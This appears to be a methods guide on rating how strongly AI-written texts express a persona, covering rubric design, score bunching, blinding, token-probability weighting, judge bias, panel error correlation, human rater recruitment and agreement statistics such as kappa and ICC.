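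If one study's average is 3.5 out of 5 and another's is 68 out of 100, a researcher can't conclude that the first persona was stronger. Every condition within a study needs the same scale. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* also recommends repeating the main comparison on a second scale. If persona prompt A beats prompt B on a 0–5 scale but not on a 0–100 scale, the difference is too fragile to rely on.

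### Bunching on a few numbers

Judges often use only a few of the available scores, a pattern Licht and colleagues call heaping. On a scale from 1 to 9, Llama 3.3 70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8. On 0–100 scales, models often choose multiples of 5 or 10, so a scale with 101 levels may have about 20 in practice. One likely cause is that round numbers are more common in the text models learn from. In one large collection, "25 percent" appears about 5 million times, compared with about 1 million for 24 or 26 percent. Later training also contributes. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that heaping was weak or absent before alignment (the training that turns a raw model into an assistant) and appeared afterwards.

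When a judge's scores bunch at a few values, the distances between scores become less reliable, more so than their order. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B ranked the advertisements about equally well when scoring without examples (correlations of .89 and .91 with the human ranking), but Llama's typical error was .29 on a 0-to-1 scale and Qwen's was .13. If a judge gives most conservative texts either 70 or 85, a slight change in wording could move a text from 70 to 85, and the researcher would report a 15-point gain. It is safer to report how often texts from the new prompt outscore texts from the old one.

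Scores can also cluster near the top of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which had judges score solutions to maths problems from 1 to 10, two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale, while two Qwen models mostly gave scores near 10. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found high scores and frequent ties among 12 judges. This is a particular problem in persona studies, where every text is supposed to express the persona strongly and the aim is to find which prompt strengthened it most.

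Scores can still bunch around certain numbers on a finer scale. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) examined the probability that judges assign to each possible score. With 99 levels, the probabilities formed many separate peaks, largely because the models favoured particular numbers. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment* found that changing the range reduced the bunching and sometimes brought scores closer to human ones. Researchers can check for bunching by plotting the scores of a few dozen varied texts before rating the rest.

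### A model scoring instruction

The instruction below asks for a score from 0 to 5. People and judges can use the same wording.

- Task: Score how strongly this text expresses American conservatism. Do not score how well written or persuasive it is, or whether you agree with it.
- Definition: American conservatism favours limited government, low taxes, free enterprise, established institutions and traditional social norms. A text can score 5 without touching on all of these.
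- Evidence: Count the positions, reasons and values that the writer puts forward. Do not count length, tone, hashtags or labels such as "as a conservative".
- 0: Nothing in the text expresses conservatism. Neutral, off-topic and left-wing texts belong here.
- 1: There is a faint sign of it, which a writer with other views could easily have produced.
- 3: The writer takes a clearly conservative position or gives a clearly conservative reason, but with real reservations.
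- 5: Conservative values drive the whole text, and the writer has no reservations. Slogans and insults are not needed. Give a 5 to any text that fits this description.
- Scores in between: Use any whole or half number.
- Mentions: If the writer quotes, explains, mocks or attacks conservative views, score only what the writer endorses.
- Refusals: If the writer declines to do the task, answer REFUSAL instead of a number. A text that does the task but avoids taking sides is not a refusal.
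- Answer: Copy out up to two phrases that support your score, or write NONE. Then give the score.

Four example texts follow, on a topic that is not in the study:

- "The council votes on Tuesday on closing the library on Sundays, which would save $90,000 a year." Score: 0.
- "Conservatives will tell you that charity can replace taxes. Look at our empty shelves and tell me it's working." Score: 0.
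- "I'd let the churches and volunteers try running Sundays before we raise anyone's taxes. If that fails, I'll pay my share." Score: 3.
- "Families here built that library with their own money, and they can keep it open the same way. The council should cut the levy and get out of the way." Score: 5.

With no definition, the instruction "Rate how conservative this text is from 0 to 100" leaves each rater to decide what conservatism means, and one may score economic policy while another scores religion or a folksy voice. The definition is meant to prevent that. Its second sentence matters for short texts, because a rater could otherwise take points off an essay on wages for not mentioning the family. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) measures 53 traits and defines each by describing the behaviour at both the high and the low end. The low end needs a description as much as the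 high end does, because without one a rater might give a left-wing text a 0 and a neutral one a 2, as if the scale ran from left-wing to conservative.

The evidence line is meant to stop raters from rewarding a label, a row of hashtags or length alone. It probably won't stop this completely, since a rater can read the rule and still be swayed.

The evidence for describing the scale points is better. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, removed the scoring criteria from a prompt for rating answers from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores fell from .666 to .591, and Llama 3.1 70B's from .641 to .555. Describing only the top and bottom points worked about as well as describing all five, so the descriptions of 1 and 3 above are more a convenience for human raters than a necessity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that longer prompts, with described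 points and more examples, raised agreement with people from .910 to .941 for toxicity but made no difference for sentiment. Much of the gain for toxicity came from correcting the misleading −3 to +3 scale. Descriptions also don't make different scales interchangeable. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, judges with a detailed rubric were as sensitive to the choice of scale as judges without one.

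The sentence about giving a 5 is for judges that most often give a score just below the maximum. Kim and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to give the top score to any fully correct or excellent answer. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, the share of maths scores that were more than 10 points away from the rescaled 0–5 score fell from 64.8 to 3.2 percent. On open-ended chat, which is closer to persona rating, it fell only from 97.1 to 71.6 percent. If a judge already gives nearly everything a 5, the sentence will make this worse and should be removed.

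The rule about mentions is for texts like the second library example, which is full of conservative vocabulary but argues against conservatives. A judge given only the bare instruction might score it 60. Writers can also express opinions as plain statements of fact. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) had judges sort answers before scoring them into refusals, answers that take a position, and answers that state one side as if it were correct. The last two both received a score from 0 to 10. A persona text that says "taxes destroy jobs" without an "I think" should likewise count as endorsing the claim.

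Without a rule for refusals, a judge has to give "I can't help with that" a number, probably a low one. An average of 2.5 could then mean that every text expressed the persona moderately, or that half were refusals scored 0 and the rest scored 5. Even the short template in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which asks for little more than a trait score from 0 to 100, has a REFUSAL option. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) resubmitted refused prompts up to five times and excluded only those that failed every time. This keeps more data, but the researcher should still report the refusal rate on the first attempt, because a prompt that needs six attempts is a poor persona prompt. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* also recalculated its results with every refusal scored at whichever end of the scale most weakened its findings. A similar check for a persona prompt is to score its refusals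 as 0 and see whether it still beats the alternative.

Example texts show raters what the descriptions leave vague. When Licht and colleagues added five random examples to the prompt for rating fear of immigration, the correlation with human rankings rose from .68 to .78 for Llama 3.1 8B and from .81 to .87 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Choosing examples to represent particular scale points didn't consistently improve it further. *Taming Variability* (2025), however, included a low, a middle and a high example in its 0–100 prompt to keep scores from crowding together. The library examples are on a separate topic so that a judge can't score essays on wages by matching their wording. Examples also risk giving every rater the researcher's own stereotype of a conservative.

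Asking for reasons before the score seems to matter less than it once did. With criteria and a model answer in the prompt, GPT-4o's correlation with people was .666 if it reasoned first and .664 if it didn't. Without a model answer, which persona texts lack, the correlations were .638 with reasoning first and .641 without. On a second benchmark, though, repeated scores without a model answer agreed better when GPT-4o reasoned first (.869 against .647). Quoted phrases are more useful in practice because they let the researcher see, for example, that a judge gave a 4 because of the word "churches". *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) builds such evidence into its scoring, and its scores were more stable when the rubric's wording changed. Its method also fixes the rubric in advance and adjusts the scores to the human scale, so the stability can't be attributed to the quoting alone.

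The wording needs a trial before the real ratings begin. In *Clash of Languages*, the raters went through 12 practice passages together, which the researchers used only to settle the instructions. For the conservatism scale, the practice set should include a neutral text, a left-wing text, a refusal and an attack on conservatives that quotes them at length. If a judge gives the neutral text a 2, the researcher can still rewrite the description of 0. After the trial, the wording has to stay fixed, and so does the order of the scale points, which can change a judge's scores according to research summarised in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026).

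## Running language-model and human raters

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two prompts makes a model write more strongly as a conservative, and has 40 topics for it to write about. Once the scoring instruction is settled, the same six steps work for people and for judges:

1. Draw texts from every condition. Here that means 40 texts from prompt A, 40 from prompt B and 40 written without a persona instruction, all on the same topics. If the model wrote several texts per topic, pick one at random, not the best one.
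2. Strip whatever gives away the condition, such as the persona instruction, the file name and the name of the model.
3. Shuffle all 120 texts together, with a new order for each human rater.
4. Score each text separately. A judge should get every text in a fresh conversation, so that the last one can't influence the next score.
5. Repeat the scoring with the same judge, with other judges or with other people.
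6. Combine the scores for each text, usually by averaging, but keep the separate scores too. Without them the researcher can't calculate agreement.

### Hiding the persona instruction

A rater who has seen the instruction can read into the text what the model left out. For example, a rater who knows that the author is meant to be a committed conservative may see a whole philosophy of small government in the shopkeeper's wish that Washington would leave the minimum wage alone, and give the remark a 7. Without the instruction, the same rater might give it a 4. The extra 3 points come from the prompt, and texts written without a persona don't get them, so the error also makes the prompt look more effective than it was.

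A few words of context can change a judge's ratings. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rate sets of 20 story ingredients from 1 to 7. They picked sets that a judge had scored almost equally without knowing the source, then showed it the same sets labelled as either its own selection or another language model's. Average scores were .29 to .57 points higher with the "own" label, and who had really chosen the ingredients made almost no difference. A persona label may have a larger or smaller effect than these authorship labels, but half a point on a 7-point scale could easily exceed the difference between two persona prompts.

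Human raters, too, are influenced by how a model is described to them. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues gave each of 162 people one of six models to work with and described it accurately, as better than it was, or as worse than it was. Before using the model, people given the flattering description rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those given the unflattering one. After three tasks the gap was smaller but still present, although the description had made no difference to the quality of the work.

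A blinded judge can still see some information besides the text it rates. The judge in *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) received a definition of the trait, the question and the answer, but not the persona instruction. Faithfulness scores depend on the persona description, so the judge has to see it. The researcher can show the same description beside texts from every condition, so that it doesn't reveal which texts were generated from it. In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), the judge reads a reply and two persona descriptions, then labels the reply as following the first, the second or neither.

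*Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) found that models scored higher at role-play when characters had their original names than when they were anonymous, and attributes the difference to what the models had memorised about the characters. A judge that recognises a famous name could also draw on what it has memorised.

Labels inside the text are harder to deal with, because deleting "as a lifelong conservative" changes the text the study is meant to measure. It is better to instruct the model in the persona prompt not to use such labels. If some still appear, the researcher can replace them with a neutral placeholder, using the same rule in every condition.

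### Scores weighted by token probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token before choosing one. A judge that answers "70" may have come close to answering "80". The weighted score uses these probabilities:

weighted score = sum of (each candidate score × its probability) / sum of the probabilities

If the judge gives 60 a probability of .2, 70 a probability of .5 and 80 a probability of .3, the score is 12 + 35 + 24 = 71. For a second text, the probabilities might be .1 for 50, .4 for 60 and .5 for 70, which gives 64. The most likely answer is 70 both times, so a researcher who recorded only that answer would miss the difference. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues more generally that taking the most likely score discards the shape of the distribution, so different assessments can end up with the same number.

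Dividing by the candidate scores' total probability matters when that total is less than 1. Suppose the judge assigns probabilities of .2, .5 and .2 to the scores 60, 70 and 80, and .1 to REFUSAL. The weighted sum is 63, and dividing by .9 gives 70. Without the division, the text would lose 7 points for a reason unrelated to conservatism. If REFUSAL has a probability of .6, though, the text should probably count as a refusal.

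Izawa and colleagues took the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4.1-mini, kept the whole numbers from 0 to 100 and calculated a weighted score from them. This works because OpenAI's models treat each of these numbers as a single token. If a model writes 70 as "7" and then "0", the first token's probabilities aren't enough.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) applies the formula to yes/no questions by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The result is between 0 and 1, but it isn't a good measure of persona strength. When asked whether a text is conservative, a judge may give "yes" a 99 percent probability and still rate the text as only mildly conservative.

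Weighted scores usually outperform single answers. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found this in *JudgeMoE*, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found the same whether judges scored texts alone, in pairs or in lists. The gain shrinks if the judge writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning has often already determined the number. Asking for quoted phrases before the score may have a similar effect. The researcher could run a second version that asks for the number alone and see whether the two versions rank the texts alike.

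### Repeated scores and control texts

If a service doesn't return token probabilities, the researcher can ask for the score several times, with the judge's randomness setting above zero, and average the answers. For example, ten answers made up of two 60s, five 70s and three 80s average 71. Repeating the request shows how much the score varies by chance, but it doesn't correct a judge that consistently gives too much weight to slogans.

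Control texts, which are texts of known strength that the researcher mixes in with the rest, can expose that kind of fault. *PoliticsBench* used its balanced reply this way. For the conservatism scale, the researcher can use new neutral and left-wing texts like those in the practice set, plus a mild and a strong conservative text written by people. If the mild and strong texts both get a 5, the judge's scores won't distinguish a good persona prompt from a better one.

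Steering a model's activations at different strengths can provide a series of control texts. *PERSONA* used four strengths, and for one trait the average score from its judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rose steadily from 42.3 to 63.3, 88.4 and 96.1. For another trait, the average rose from 54.8 to 96.1 and then stayed there. The last three batches of text may have expressed that trait about equally strongly, or their scores may have been too near the top of the scale to show a difference. The steering setting doesn't establish how strongly a text expresses the trait, so people still need to rank at least some of these texts.

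### The anthropomorphism study as a model protocol

*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) is a good study to copy. It measures how often chatbots behave like people, for example by claiming a childhood or expressing empathy. Four chatbots each held 960 five-turn conversations with a simulated user. A program counted first-person pronouns, and three judge models from different developers labelled the other 13 behaviours as present or absent.

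For each behaviour, the judges received a definition and examples of messages that did not show it. In a pilot, adding positive examples had led to more false alarms. Each judge assessed each message three times, writing a short explanation and then "yes" or "no". The judge's most common answer became its vote, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two judges voted for it. In total, the judges gave 561,600 answers for each chatbot.

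Ibrahim and colleagues also had 37 professional raters label a sample of 924 turns, chosen to include extra examples of rare behaviours. Three raters labelled each turn. The instructions described the messages as a conversation between two people, so the raters weren't told that a chatbot had written them.

What makes the study a useful model is that it reports four kinds of agreement:

| Who is compared | What the study found |
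|---|---|
| One judge with itself | All three answers matched in the vast majority of cases |
| Judges with each other | Each pair agreed about as often as the other pairs, with some differences for empathy and validation |
| People with each other | Agreement ranged from 56 percent for empathy to 96 percent for explicit references to a relationship with the user |
| Judges with people | Usually as high as agreement between people, or higher, though GPT-4 Turbo was an exception for validation |

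The first row suggests that one answer per judge would have been enough, and the researchers conclude the same. However, most behaviours were absent from most messages, which makes it easier for a judge to give the same answer each time. The second row indicates that no judge was constantly outvoted by the other two.

The last two rows need to be read together because if two people agree on empathy only 56 percent of the time, we can't reasonably expect a judge to agree with either of them 90 percent of the time. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers compared the judges with one of the three people, chosen at random for each turn, and calculated agreement between people from the other two only.

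Matching the human raters is still a low standard, because their agreement with each other was poor on every behaviour, with Krippendorff's alpha (which corrects for chance) between .10 and .62. The judges' majority vote matched the human majority least well on empathy, with a weighted precision of .64.

The study then tested the labels' validity by having 1,101 people talk to a chatbot that, according to the same judges, showed either many or few of the behaviours. Those whose chatbot showed many rated it as more human-like, with an average of 4.00 out of 5 compared with 3.25, so the labels corresponded to something ordinary users noticed.

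To rate persona strength, a researcher would replace the yes/no question with a 0–5 score and the majority vote with an average. The judge models are from 2024, so the agreement figures may not apply to newer models.

### Preferences for familiar, longer or first-placed text

Judges tend to favour text from their own developer's models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) choose between answers written by other models from those families. Each family's judge picked that family's answers more often than the other three judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Comparing judges in this way accounts for differences in answer quality. Qwen's answers were the best on average, so the other judges often picked them too. Checking only whether each judge picked its own family's answers more often than other answers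 would have made Qwen look badly biased and Yi unbiased, when the corrected figure was 7.6 points for both.

Controlling for answer length and quality didn't remove the judges' preference for text from their own model family. Familiarity seems to be part of the cause. Text from a judge's own family was roughly twice as predictable to it, per token, as text from other families, and adding predictability to the statistical model reduced the preference by 61 percent.

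Those models date from 2024, but studies from November 2026 still find the problem. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Even Qwen, whose answer came first in fewer than 1 percent of judgments, ranked it higher than the rest of the panel did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 percent of the bias. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found self-preference in five of its six judges, with Claude Haiku 4.5 close to zero.

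Chae and colleagues' blind test seems to contradict this, because the preference disappeared after they excluded two judges that used little of the scale and adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. But their judges rated choices from a fixed list of story ingredients, so there was no model-written prose to recognise. The most likely explanation is that much of the bias comes from wording, which a researcher can't remove.

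If one model wrote all 120 texts, a judge's bias toward that model's prose probably raises the scores in every condition by a similar amount, so the difference between prompts A and B changes little. But if the study compares how convincingly GPT and Claude play a conservative, the bias directly affects the result, so the judges should come from developers whose models wrote none of the texts.

Earlier research cited by Chae and colleagues found that judges prefer wordier answers, but the judges that Norman and colleagues tested did not. A longer text may deserve a higher rating for a conservative persona, because it has more room for conservative reasons. To test whether length itself affects scores, a researcher can plot scores against word counts within each condition, then pad a few control texts with neutral sentences and see whether their scores change.

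Pairwise comparisons can also depend on the order of the answers. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges named a different winner in 55.4 percent of cases. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same reply won both times. This removes simple favouritism towards the first position but turns many comparisons into ties.

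### Errors that a panel shares

Averaging removes the errors of individual judges but not those that every judge makes, such as extra credit for hashtags. Errors that the judges only partly share reduce the value of a panel in a way that researchers can calculate. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*:

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If judges' errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), ten judges count as ten independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges (five open-weight models with two prompts each) on choosing the better of two replies. Their errors had an average correlation of .21, so the ten counted as about 3.5 independent judges.

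Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were more correlated. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91 to 93 percent of the time, and their errors had a correlation of .56, which made the three models equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as similar between models from different developers as between models from the same developer, so using models from three companies doesn't necessarily make a panel diverse.

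Mixing strong and weak judges made their errors more independent but didn't produce the most accurate panel. A panel of six leading models and five weaker ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, and its majority vote was correct 91.5 percent of the time. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3 percent, so making different mistakes from the other judges is not enough to make a weak judge useful.

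*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an even larger loss. Nine models from seven families judged how two sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The panel was equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The best single judge roughly matched the panel on one dataset and clearly beat it on two others.

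Unlike these tasks, rating persona strength has no right answers, so a researcher needs people to rate perhaps 50 to 100 of the texts to estimate the judges' shared error. A judge's error on a text is its score minus the average human score, and the average correlation between judges' errors goes into the formula. Noise in the human averages will make these errors look somewhat more correlated than they are.

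Shared error also affects significance tests. Ten judges who score 100 texts produce 1,000 scores, but the study has only 100 texts. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 pairs from one part of their benchmark. They found a significant difference in 79 percent of samples when they treated every vote as independent, and in 52 percent when they treated each pair as one observation. A persona study should therefore average the panel's scores for each text before it compares conditions.

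Some panels use an extra judge to settle disputes. *PersonaArena* (2026) uses three judges and adds GPT-4o-mini if their scores differ by more than a set amount. This produces a single score, but a text that judges disagree on may be ambiguous, so the original scores are worth reporting too.

### PersonaEval and the recognition of speakers

Language-model judges may also be poor at the more basic task of recognising characters. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaEval*, gave models a line of dialogue from a known character, a reply from an unknown one, and profiles of four or five candidates. The dialogue came from novels, screenplays and educational videos. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the right speaker in 68.8 percent of cases, compared with 90.8 percent for people.

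These two figures come from different sets of items. The researchers started with over 110,000 items and kept the 28,565 on which another model, Qwen-max, gave the right answer a probability of 50 percent or less. The models were therefore tested on hard cases, and would presumably score higher on ordinary dialogue. The 20 human volunteers, all university students, answered 50 items chosen from those that DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong. Zhou and colleagues argue that this was a demanding test for the humans. The results do show that people find some items easy that models get wrong, but they don't show how large the gap is between people and the best model judge, because nobody compared the two on the same items.

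Some items are also faulty. One lists both "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" as candidates. Another marks Tywin Lannister as the correct speaker, although its explanation supports Tyrion.

All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and there appears to be no re-run with 2026 models. Scores were rising quickly, from 33.4 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 58.2 percent for GPT-4.1 and 68.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Quoting 68.8 percent as the accuracy of today's judges would therefore be a mistake.

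In one item, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the reply tells Harry that he is becoming obsessed with Malfoy. A reader can work out that Ron is speaking, but a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a probability of .75 because the reply sounded measured and logical. A judge with this habit, when rating a shopkeeper persona, would give too much weight to a folksy voice and too little to what the shopkeeper says about wages.

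In the study, models trained to reason at length were better judges. QwQ-32B scored 54.0 percent, compared with 37.7 percent for Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size. Asking a model three or five times and combining its answers made almost no difference.

### Recruiting and training human raters

Human raters need to be able to read the texts closely, and researchers need to check that a program isn't doing the rating for them. Morabito and colleagues recruited fluent English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They accepted only people who had completed more than 100 studies with an approval rate of at least 98 percent. Three questions tested participants' attention. The web pages also contained a button that people couldn't see but automated browsers could, and hidden keywords that would turn up in the chat logs if a program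 had copied the page. The researchers reviewed all the submissions without knowing which condition they came from, and removed and replaced ten participants before analysing any results. Persona studies need similar checks, because a rater who pastes the texts into a chatbot may submit the chatbot's rating instead of their own.

Training should concentrate on the cases that the definition leaves open. Ibrahim and colleagues explained that "I love going on walks with my dad" implies that the speaker has a father and can walk, whereas "Going on walks with your dad sounds like a great idea" implies neither. Training for conservatism might similarly contrast a text that reports a conservative argument with one that endorses it. Raters can score five or ten practice texts, see the agreed scores with reasons, and then take a short test on new texts. Training, like the example texts in the instruction,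 can pass on the researcher's own stereotype. Raters would then agree more, but their scores would be less informative about how other readers would judge the texts.

Even expert raters can disagree or do poorly. Awuni and colleagues had three graduate-level language researchers compare 400 pairs of answers, and excluded one rater under quality rules set in advance. The remaining two gave the same verdict 66.5 percent of the time. Without rules set in advance, a researcher could drop whichever rater disagrees with the hypothesis.

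Three ratings per text is a common choice, but one unusual reader can then shift the average a lot. Scores of 6, 6 and 0 average 4, a score that no reader gave. Le Mens and Gallego's benchmark used about 20 readers per tweet. To choose a number between three and 20, a researcher could have ten people rate 20 texts and check how far the averages from three or five of those people fall from the average of all ten.

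If human raters are checking a judge, the texts they see also need to differ by realistic amounts. Izawa and colleagues gave three people pairs of texts and asked which text in each pair showed a trait more strongly. Their judge had scored one text above 80 for the trait and the other between 10 and 30. The people agreed with the judge 92.8 percent of the time. This supports using the judge to detect large differences, but it isn't evidence that the judge can distinguish a 60 from a 70, as it would need to when comparing two good persona prompts.

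Some disagreement between raters isn't error. Kohli cites earlier research showing that people disagree systematically about how sentences relate, not just because of noise. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that norms about empathy and emotional expression differ between cultures. Identities are at least as open to interpretation, and people who hold one may read its signs differently from people who only know it from outside.

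Suppose three conservatives score the shopkeeper's text 3, 3 and 4 for conservatism because he sounds to them like any small employer worried about costs. Three progressives give it 7, 8 and 8. The overall average of 5.5 doesn't represent either group's view, and adding more raters in the same proportions won't fix that. If the same split appears across many texts, the two groups probably judge conservatism differently. The disagreement is more likely to be noise if the high and low scores come from different people each time.

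To tell the two apart, a researcher has to recruit several raters from each relevant group for every text, record their backgrounds after they rate so that the questions don't influence the scores, and report each group's average. For political personas, the obvious groups are partisan readers, whose scores are discussed with the ratings of ideology. The researcher also has to decide whose reading the study is about. If the study claims that the shopkeeper sounds conservative to conservatives, his score is the conservative raters' average, 3.3.

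## Calculating how far raters agree

When two raters have scored the same texts, a researcher can summarise their agreement with several statistics, which can give very different results. For one invented set of five texts, the standard statistics range from −.19 to 1. They measure different things, so the right choice depends on how the researcher will use the scores.

### Agreement on labels

Percent agreement is the number of texts that two raters label alike, divided by the total number of texts. Some of the matches may be due to chance.

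Suppose two raters label 100 texts from a conservative persona as "expressed" or "absent". Both label 90 of them "expressed". Each rater also labels 5 texts "expressed" that the other labels "absent", and they never both choose "absent". They agree on 90 percent of the texts, but each uses "expressed" 95 percent of the time, and two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree slightly more often.

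Cohen's kappa shows how far agreement exceeds chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the probability that both raters say "expressed" plus the probability that both say "absent", which here is .95 × .95 + .05 × .05 = .905. Kappa is therefore (.90 − .905) / (1 − .905), or about −.05, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

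The raters may still be competent. Too few of the 100 texts are candidates for "absent" to show whether the raters would recognise one. If the researcher adds 100 neutral texts and both raters call them all "absent", kappa rises to .90, although the raters still disagree about the same ten texts. This matters for persona studies, where nearly every text is supposed to express the persona.

The same thing happens with real data. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), two people marking GPT-5's answers to open-ended maths questions agreed 70 percent of the time, but their kappa was 0.00, probably because one mark was much more common than the other. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures because of this effect.

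Gwet's AC1 is another option, which estimates chance agreement differently. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes it as more stable when one label dominates. For the original 100 texts, it is about .89. That looks better than −.05, but the raters have still never agreed that a text lacks the persona, so adding neutral texts is a better remedy than changing the statistic.

### Agreement on scores

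Suppose a person scores five texts 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 for conservatism, and a judge scores each one 2 points higher, at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.

| Statistic | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often are the scores identical? | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | How far do identical scores exceed chance? | −.19 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | How small are the differences, compared with chance? | .80 |
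| Krippendorff's alpha | The same, for any number of raters and with gaps in the data | .80 |
| Pearson correlation | Do the scores rise together along a straight line? | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | Do the raters put the texts in the same order? | 1 |
| ICC, one rater | How far can we rely on one rater's score? | .83 |
| ICC, mean of two raters | How far can we rely on the average? | .91 |

Plain kappa is a poor choice for scores because it treats 6 against 8 as no better than 0 against 10. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by its squared size:

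weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference observed / average squared difference expected by chance)

The observed differences are all 2, so the average squared difference is 4. To find the average expected by chance, the researcher pairs every human score with every judge score, which gives 20. Weighted kappa is 1 − 4/20 = .80.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

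For scores, disagreement usually means the squared difference. For labels, it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Alpha estimates chance disagreement from all the raters' pooled scores. It still works if some raters skipped some texts, which is useful when the instructions allow "NA" or REFUSAL.

The Pearson correlation measures whether a text that is above one rater's average is also above the other's:

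*r* = Σ(*x* − mean of *x*)(*y* − mean of *y*) / √(Σ(*x* − mean of *x*)² × Σ(*y* − mean of *y*)²)

Here *x* and *y* are the two raters' scores for a text, and Σ is the sum over all the texts. Spearman's version applies the same formula to ranks. Both equal 1 in the example because a constant gap between the raters' scores affects neither. *BenGER* (2026), which tests models on German legal reasoning, notes that this also applies to a judge that is always too strict. It therefore also reports the average error in points and a kappa for pass-or-fail decisions. In the conservatism example, with a pass mark of 5, two texts would pass by the human scores and three by the judge's.

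The intraclass correlation (ICC) does count the gap. It divides the variation in scores into three parts. Text variance comes from differences between texts, and rater variance from some raters scoring higher than others overall. Error variance is whatever remains, such as one rater's unusually high score for one text. For a single rater,

ICC = text variance / (text variance + rater variance + error variance)

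In the example, these variances are 10, 2 and 0, so the ICC is 10/12 = .83. For the mean of *k* raters, the unwanted parts shrink:

ICC of the mean = text variance / (text variance + (rater variance + error variance) / *k*)

With two raters this is 10/11 = .91. It is the reliability of the average of the two scores, so it doesn't measure how well the judge matches the person.

Software estimates the variances from three "mean squares". For *n* texts and *k* raters:

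- MS(text) = *k* × the sum of squared distances between each text's mean and the overall mean, divided by *n* − 1.
- MS(rater) = *n* × the sum of squared distances between each rater's mean and the overall mean, divided by *k* − 1.
- MS(error) = the sum of squares that neither of these explains, divided by (*n* − 1)(*k* − 1).

The text variance is then (MS(text) − MS(error)) / *k*, the rater variance is (MS(rater) − MS(error)) / *n*, and the error variance is MS(error). In the example, the mean squares are 20, 10 and 0.

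This is the absolute-agreement form, which Li and colleagues used to compare rating scales. The consistency ICC leaves out the rater variance and would be 1 here. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both, because a consistency ICC above the absolute-agreement ICC shows that some raters score systematically higher than others. Both forms assume that the same raters scored every text. If each text had a different set of raters, as often happens online, the researcher needs the one-way ICC, which can't separate rater variance from error.

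Consistency is often enough for comparing persona prompts A and B. A judge that adds 2 points to every text's score raises both averages by 2, so the difference between them stays the same. Absolute agreement matters when the researcher interprets the scores themselves, for example by reporting that a persona averages 7 out of 10 or by discarding every text below 5.

### How the choice of texts changes agreement

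In the example, the judge scores every text exactly 2 points higher than the person does, so the rater variance is 2 whichever texts are included. The single-rater ICC still changes with the spread of the texts. It is .83 for all five texts, which have a text variance of 10. With only the middle three, which the person scored 2, 4 and 6, the text variance is 4 and the ICC falls to .67. With only the two extremes, which the person scored 0 and 8, the text variance is 32 and the ICC rises to .94.

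James notes that researchers often treat an ICC above .75 as strong. The same two raters' ICC passes that threshold when calculated on all five texts, but not when calculated on only three of them. A fixed threshold therefore means little unless researchers also report how varied the texts were.

In Li and colleagues' results, the average gap between the human and judge panels was 8.5 percent of the 0–5 scale for replies to instructions and 13 percent for toxic statements. Yet the ICC was only .517 for the replies, compared with .862 for toxicity. This is most likely because the replies varied less in quality, so a small gap between the panels was large relative to the differences between replies.

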